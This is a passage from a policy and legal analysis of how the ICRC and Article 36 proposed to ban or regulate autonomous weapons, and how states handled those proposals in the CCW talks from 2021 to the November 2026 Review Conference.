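A gun that defends a ship against missiles stays legal under both schemes. Its targets are military by nature, and its crew can supervise it and switch it off. The two schemes might lead to different results if the ship entered a busy strait. The ICRC gave the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, as an example of a suitable place to use autonomous weapons. A strict rule against using them near civilians could forbid automatic mode where merchant ships pass. Article 36 would let the captain use automatic mode if the captain understood what else might trigger the gun and could still make a sound legal judgement.

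A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensors find a target. Neither scheme would ban one that targets military radars, provided its users understand how it works. Under Article 36's obligations, users would have to know whether a civilian airport's radar could also match its target profile, and limit where and for how long the munition searches. The ICRC's requirement for supervision is harder to meet. Militaries want such weapons partly to continue an attack when the enemy jams their communications, but an operator whose link is jammed cannot call the munition off. The ICRC later accepted a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where supervision is not feasible. It also accepted that a commander attacking an air-defence system could weigh the military value of each radar strike as part of the whole attack, but every possible strike would still have to be lawful.

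Both schemes would ban a sentry gun that fires when it detects a human heat shape, even inside a fenced zone that civilians cannot enter. Some sentry guns at borders and military bases already pick out people by themselves, but as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise them to fire, which keeps them outside both definitions. A border gun may also operate in peacetime, when human rights law applies and IHL does not. Human rights law restricts killing much more tightly, and Article 36 acknowledged that it might rule out some of the options in *Target profiles*. The wording of the ICRC's proposed ban does not limit it to war, so states could apply it at a peacetime border, but the ICRC's arguments and its other proposed limits are about armed conflict.

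The hardest case is a drone that attacks vehicles using a target profile built by machine learning. Article 36's ban would cover it if commanders did not know which characteristics make it fire. Whether the ICRC's ban would cover it depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". If engineers test the drone on thousands of vehicles and measure a very low error rate, they can predict its average performance quite well without being able to explain why it attacks a particular truck. The ICRC asks for effects that people can both predict and explain, which suggests that good test results would not be enough. In a later statement, the ICRC said the ban covers weapons that learn targets during use and "perhaps" weapons controlled by machine learning in general, so it had not fully settled the point.

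If the drone passed that test, both schemes could allow it to attack tanks. Attacking trucks that soldiers had borrowed from civilians would break the ICRC's suggested restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36 would instead consider whether civilian trucks were driving in the same area. Both schemes would allow attacks on targets with people inside. The ICRC wrote that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, yet Maurer named tanks as acceptable targets, the same compromise that Article 36 made in 2019.

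### The main objections

Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants at almost any time, so why should a sensor not select them? Both organisations reply that it takes human judgement to recognise the wounded and those who surrender. The ICRC noted in its later paper that states do not even agree about the white flag. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The argument for human judgement is strong in a town, where civilians and fighters mix, and weaker in a trench system that civilians left months ago, although a weapon might shoot the wounded there too. If engineers could solve the problem of recognising them, the ban would rest on ethics alone. That would probably not persuade someone who thinks shelling a trench shows the soldiers in it no more respect than an autonomous weapon would. The landmine precedent supports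 the ban only partly, because states banned anti-personnel mines after long experience of their indiscriminate effects, and there was no comparable record for newer autonomous weapons.

Governments that consider existing law sufficient can cite the ICRC's own view that some unpredictable weapons are already illegal. But states disagree about what the existing rules mean. SIPRI (2023) described a dispute over how specific a "specific military objective" must be when a weapon works from a target profile. On one reading, a class of targets is enough, so a commander could direct a weapon at "enemy tanks in this valley" without choosing a particular tank. National weapon reviews cannot resolve the dispute, since each government applies its own reading. The ICRC later complained that a text which only repeats that unlawful weapons are unlawful "adds nothing". These are good reasons to negotiate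 more detailed rules, but states would have to interpret "unpredictable" too. The argument that existing law is sufficient has less force against the proposed ban on targeting people, where the ICRC was openly asking for a new rule.

Some proponents expect autonomous weapons to comply with IHL better than frightened or exhausted soldiers do. The ICRC answered that people are responsible for an attack in either case, so the comparison should be between people using ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. A commander using an autonomous weapon knows less about what it will hit and when. Better sensors and image recognition can also help people who choose the targets themselves, so an army doesn't have to give up that choice to benefit from the technology.

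This improves the comparison but doesn't settle it. People who choose their own targets also make mistakes, and when the enemy has jammed communications, the practical alternative to an autonomous munition may be an artillery barrage. The ICRC asserted that autonomy makes the existing difficulties worse, but it gave no casualty figures or trial results to support this. Its answer shows that accuracy alone is a poor argument for autonomy. Whether some autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians in particular battles is an empirical question, and the ICRC's ethical objection to targeting people with such weapons doesn't depend on the answer.

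### Reactions in May 2021

Outside experts expected the position to matter because the ICRC had taken it. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that many states would take their cues from the ICRC. He thought the position drew on the views of both the campaigners and the US government, which had stressed compliance with existing law. If the recommendations gained support, he expected the debate to turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". Sauer, who had himself argued for regulation, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" and recalled the ICRC's influence on the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Other comment was hostile, including Cox's *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*.

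Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) presented the position as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons. This overstates it, because the ICRC would have left many autonomous weapons legal. Human Rights Watch also thought the decision might be a turning point, because every arms treaty adopted in recent decades had involved the ICRC's support and participation.

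Article 36 responded the following week with *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, which described an "emerging consensus" on a structure combining prohibitions with regulation. It found that structure in an opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee, and "a similar structure" in its own work and in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' treaty elements. Article 36 did not say that the ICRC had adopted its scheme. It had some reason to present the structure as common ground, since governments wary of campaigners might accept an idea more readily if the ICRC and an official French committee seemed to share it.

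Article 36 also used the occasion to call for negotiations, and cited a UN expert panel's report on the war in Libya as a clear sign that such weapons were coming into use. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down retreating forces in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Human Rights Watch quoted the same passage but named only the Kargu-2 as the attacker, leaving out the drones. The passage describes what the munition could do, but does not establish that one chose and struck a person by itself. Two months after the date on the panel's report, the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use other than mines.

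## June 2021 to November 2026: what states did with the shared structure

The CCW's parties could first act on the ICRC's recommendations at their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The United States had just proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and Russia did not want new law either. The conference opened no negotiations and gave the GGE two more weeks of meetings, in March and July 2022 (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). Over the next five years, most governments came to support banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, but the parties never agreed to ban the ones that target people.

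### One label, different bans

In July 2022 France and Germany, together with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Delegates came to call this kind of structure a "two-tier approach". Article 36 had published the structure in 2019, but the label seems to have come into common use around 2022.

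The European ban had little in common with either organisation's. It would not cover a sentry gun that fires at any human heat shape, as long as an officer had switched the gun on and answered to a commander. Few armies want a weapon outside their own chain of command, so the seven governments were offering to give up little. Moyes had suggested in 2019 that Germany's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon could describe what to ban, and the proposal does roughly that. But he also wanted a ban on targeting people.

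Australia, the United States and several allies stayed even closer to existing law. Their 2023 draft articles would prohibit weapons that IHL already forbids and set out measures to keep other weapons compliant with it. A government could therefore support two tiers without agreeing to ban any weapon that was still legal. An earlier GGE report had listed prohibiting and regulating on the basis of IHL as one of states' options, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

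States found it easier to agree on how to regulate the remaining weapons. In May 2023 the GGE agreed by consensus that states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Article 36 and the ICRC had both proposed such limits, as had the ICRC's joint report with SIPRI. The GGE set no figures, and the phrase "where necessary" let each government decide when the limits applied.

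That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to finish by 2026. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* followed the ICRC's 2021 scheme closely, with the same two bans and similar limits on all other autonomous weapons. The UN's most senior official now backed the ICRC's recommendations, and governments could cite them as a UN position.

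The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes, and another a year later with 166. In 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution, which called on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The resolutions are not binding, and voting for them did not mean endorsing either ban.

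### The rolling text and Article 36's comments

In November 2023 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). This let states work on the content of rules before deciding whether those rules would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined their proposals in a "rolling text" that he revised until September 2026.

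Article 36 annotated the July 2024 version line by line and circulated its notes to help delegations prepare their talking points. In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, it warmly welcomed the definition of an autonomous weapon because it largely matched the ICRC's, the Campaign's and Article 36's own. To explain the definition, Article 36 quoted the ICRC's description of a weapon that strikes on the basis of a generalised "target profile", a term Article 36 had used since 2019. The quotation is no evidence of where Article 36 got the idea, because it made sense to quote the ICRC to diplomats who trusted the ICRC more than Article 36.

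The draft's rule on unpredictable weapons forbade the use of weapons whose effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Article 36 traced this wording to the draft articles by Australia and its partners, some of whom opposed a treaty. The rule is weaker than the ban the ICRC wanted, because it depends on what IHL already requires and does not require anyone to be able to explain the weapon's effects. The draft separately called for a weapon's effects to be "adequately" predictable and explainable. Article 36 valued the rule mainly as a reason for concrete limits on time, area and scale.

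The draft contained no ban on targeting people. Article 36 asked for a "categorical prohibition" and repeated its arguments about dignity and about how quickly a person's status can change. It also criticised the draft for addressing biased data by having states review their data sets. Software trained on data that reflect racism or sexism may misidentify some groups more often than others, and Article 36 doubted that reviewers could find and remove enough of the bias to make killing people on the basis of such data acceptable. A ban on targeting people would remove most of the problem, because target profiles of objects such as warships do not classify people by race.

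The draft's rules for other weapons partly followed both schemes. They limited target types, duration, area, scale and the number of engagements, the last of which Article 36 had suggested in August 2019. They also listed human deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms. Article 36 accepted these mechanisms but cautioned against seeing them as a solution in themselves, while the ICRC still wanted effective supervision as a separate requirement.

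Article 36 thought the November 2024 draft showed the text moving in a positive direction. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* applied the label "two-tier structure" to the draft's rules on human control, which combined a positive obligation with a prohibition. Article 36 also found two major gaps in the draft, which did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects in the place where they use it, and dealt too weakly with anti-personnel systems.

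That draft did restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC had suggested in 2021. Article 36 read this as an indirect attempt to deal with anti-personnel systems, since a weapon restricted to objects such as tanks and radars may not target people. It wanted states to discuss the problem directly and write more effective rules. Article 36's own scheme had no such restriction.

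Article 36 also objected to the draft's description of a weapon as "an integrated combination" of parts. A manufacturer might put the sensor on one drone and the explosive on another, then claim that neither was an autonomous weapon because the phrase covers only a single physical unit. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) uses "functionally integrated combination" instead. Under the same version, a weapon does not fall outside the definition merely because an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Article 36 had worried about that loophole since 2013, but other delegations could see it too.

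### The ICRC's requests of 2025 and 2026

The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 set aside ethics, accountability and human rights law and argued from IHL alone. It reasoned that because users do not know what the weapon will strike, a commander must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it operates, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. There are few possible strikes to consider when a munition searches for radars over an empty plain for an hour, but far too many when it does so over a city for a day. The commander can therefore make this judgment only if the weapon and its surroundings are tightly limited.

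The ICRC had also become firmer about those limits. In 2021 it had offered restricting use to places without civilians as an example of a limit, but the 2025 paper made that restriction the limit itself. States were moving the other way. At a consultation in January 2026, participants complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, and one delegation wanted unpredictable systems banned, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. After the March session, WILPF, the women's peace organisation that publishes those reports, relayed a Belgian warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

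In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft report that restored some of the missing wording. Paragraph 32 prohibited using weapons when nobody can anticipate their effects and limit them as IHL requires, and paragraph 39 required predictability and explainability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published that August, lists both provisions among those that states must keep. The ICRC considered the text good enough to open negotiations but said that two omissions significantly undermined it. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the December 2025 text had included.

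The ICRC proposed a flat rule that states restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a restriction it had given only as an example in 2021. Its justification was again that a civilian object can quickly gain and lose military status, this time with the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

The ICRC drafted a new paragraph, 35 bis, on weapons that target people. It would prohibit developing or using weapons that fire in response to the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", whether by design or because of how someone uses them, and weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way. The quoted wording is almost identical to that of the 1997 landmine treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". This wording would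 cover a gun wired to a simple motion sensor, which needs no image of a person. The part about profiles would cover a drone that recognises human shapes from high above, where lawyers might dispute whether a person was in "proximity". Because the paragraph covers use as well as design, soldiers could not load profiles of people into a weapon built to attack vehicles.

In 2021 the ICRC described this ban only in terms of the use of force against people. In 2026 it added the test Article 36 had proposed in 2019, which was whether the profile describes a person. This is the closest match in wording between the two organisations' bans. But by 2021 Human Rights Watch had also written of profiles that represent people, and the ICRC could have taken the wording from it or from any government that had read the campaigners' papers.

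The ICRC's reasons had also moved closer to Article 36's. In its 2024 comments, Article 36 had urged states to consider human rights law. The ICRC now argued, citing the UN human rights office, that police forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons and that using them would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It added that armed groups and criminals might obtain such weapons.

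By then the landmine treaty was a less encouraging precedent. Several European states had recently withdrawn from it over threats from Russia, ThePrint noted in March 2026. In the same report, In den Bosch said that states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline. On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, writing that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They called the Review Conference in November the clearest path to negotiations.

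### The report of 4 September 2026

The GGE's last session opened on 31 August. On 3 September the chair, In den Bosch, presented a revised draft. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his explanation of the changes. He had removed the old paragraph 34, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. It was one of four paragraphs of prohibitions that the ICRC had just asked states to retain. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

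He also changed a provision on understanding to require only that a weapon's use and effects can be understood, since nobody can ensure that a person actually understands the weapon. This partly filled the first gap that Article 36 had identified in 2024. A manufacturer could meet the requirement with a good manual, even if the officer using the weapon had never read it.

Switzerland told the meeting that it would check whether the draft kept the logic of the two-tier approach, with clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others. It said that on a first reading the draft did. The ICRC had asked for prohibitions that go beyond existing IHL, but a text that only restated existing prohibitions could pass Switzerland's test.

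The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The rule on weapons with uncontrollable effects, in paragraph 32, probably survived. The chair mentioned no change to that paragraph on 3 September, and according to a UN transcript, Turkey still listed it the next day, shortly before the adoption, among the paragraphs containing the word "must". Neither of the ICRC's additions seems to have made it into the report. When In den Bosch summarised the report a week later, he mentioned no ban on targeting people and no restriction to military objectives by nature. Turkey also joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, which would have been hard to say if it had contained paragraph 35 bis.

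Turkey added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It opposed using the text as the basis for a binding instrument. Its statement indicates how little the consensus committed governments to.

The definition in the report covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Both Article 36 and the ICRC had considered the word "lethal" unnecessary, because death is an effect of an attack and does not change how the weapon selects its target. Paragraph 25 also replaced "integrated" with parts "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same, but the lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thought the new wording could cover loose networks of sensors and computers that might contribute to an attack. If so, states would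 have to review far more equipment under article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

The chair recorded an interpretation relevant to the dispute about "specific" targets. Targets count as a specific group if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves. If they have only given the weapon a class of objects and it selects among them, it is an autonomous weapon under the definition. Both organisations had built their schemes on this distinction, and the GGE followed it here.

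Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. At a preparatory meeting later that month, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria also cited the appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric when asking for a mandate to negotiate.

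### The Review Conference in November

By then, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and again in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 states voted for a new General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

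Russia had objected in September, telling the UN preparatory meeting that IHL already applied in full, that nobody had made a convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to choose how, which would preserve the vagueness that Article 36 had criticised in British policy in 2013. Some autonomous weapons may reduce harm, as Russia claimed, but that is not an argument against banning the unpredictable ones.

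The conference met from 16 November. At its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate one, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States had long maintained that existing law, supplemented by non-binding commitments, was enough. On 18 November the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The ICRC had left Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" out of its 2021 position, but many in Geneva had used it for years.

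The talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections that remained unresolved after an all-night session. The parties dropped Schialer's negotiations and instead told the GGE "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the work will continue until 2028 and that the GGE is to recommend whether the result should bind states.

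The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the Campaign called it the lowest common denominator. Both views have some merit. Since 2023 the GGE had been allowed to formulate only elements of an instrument, and it may now draft the instrument itself. Diplomats also speak of "elaborating" treaties, so this wording lets governments that want a treaty work towards one. But Russia and the United States must still consent to every paragraph and to making any of it binding.

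In its July 2024 comments, Article 36 had predicted that states would weaken the rolling text and would not conclude a treaty in the CCW. It advised them to look for a forum where nobody could block progress, perhaps through the General Assembly. The ICRC had put its hopes in the Review Conference. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argued that there was an "urgent need to revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
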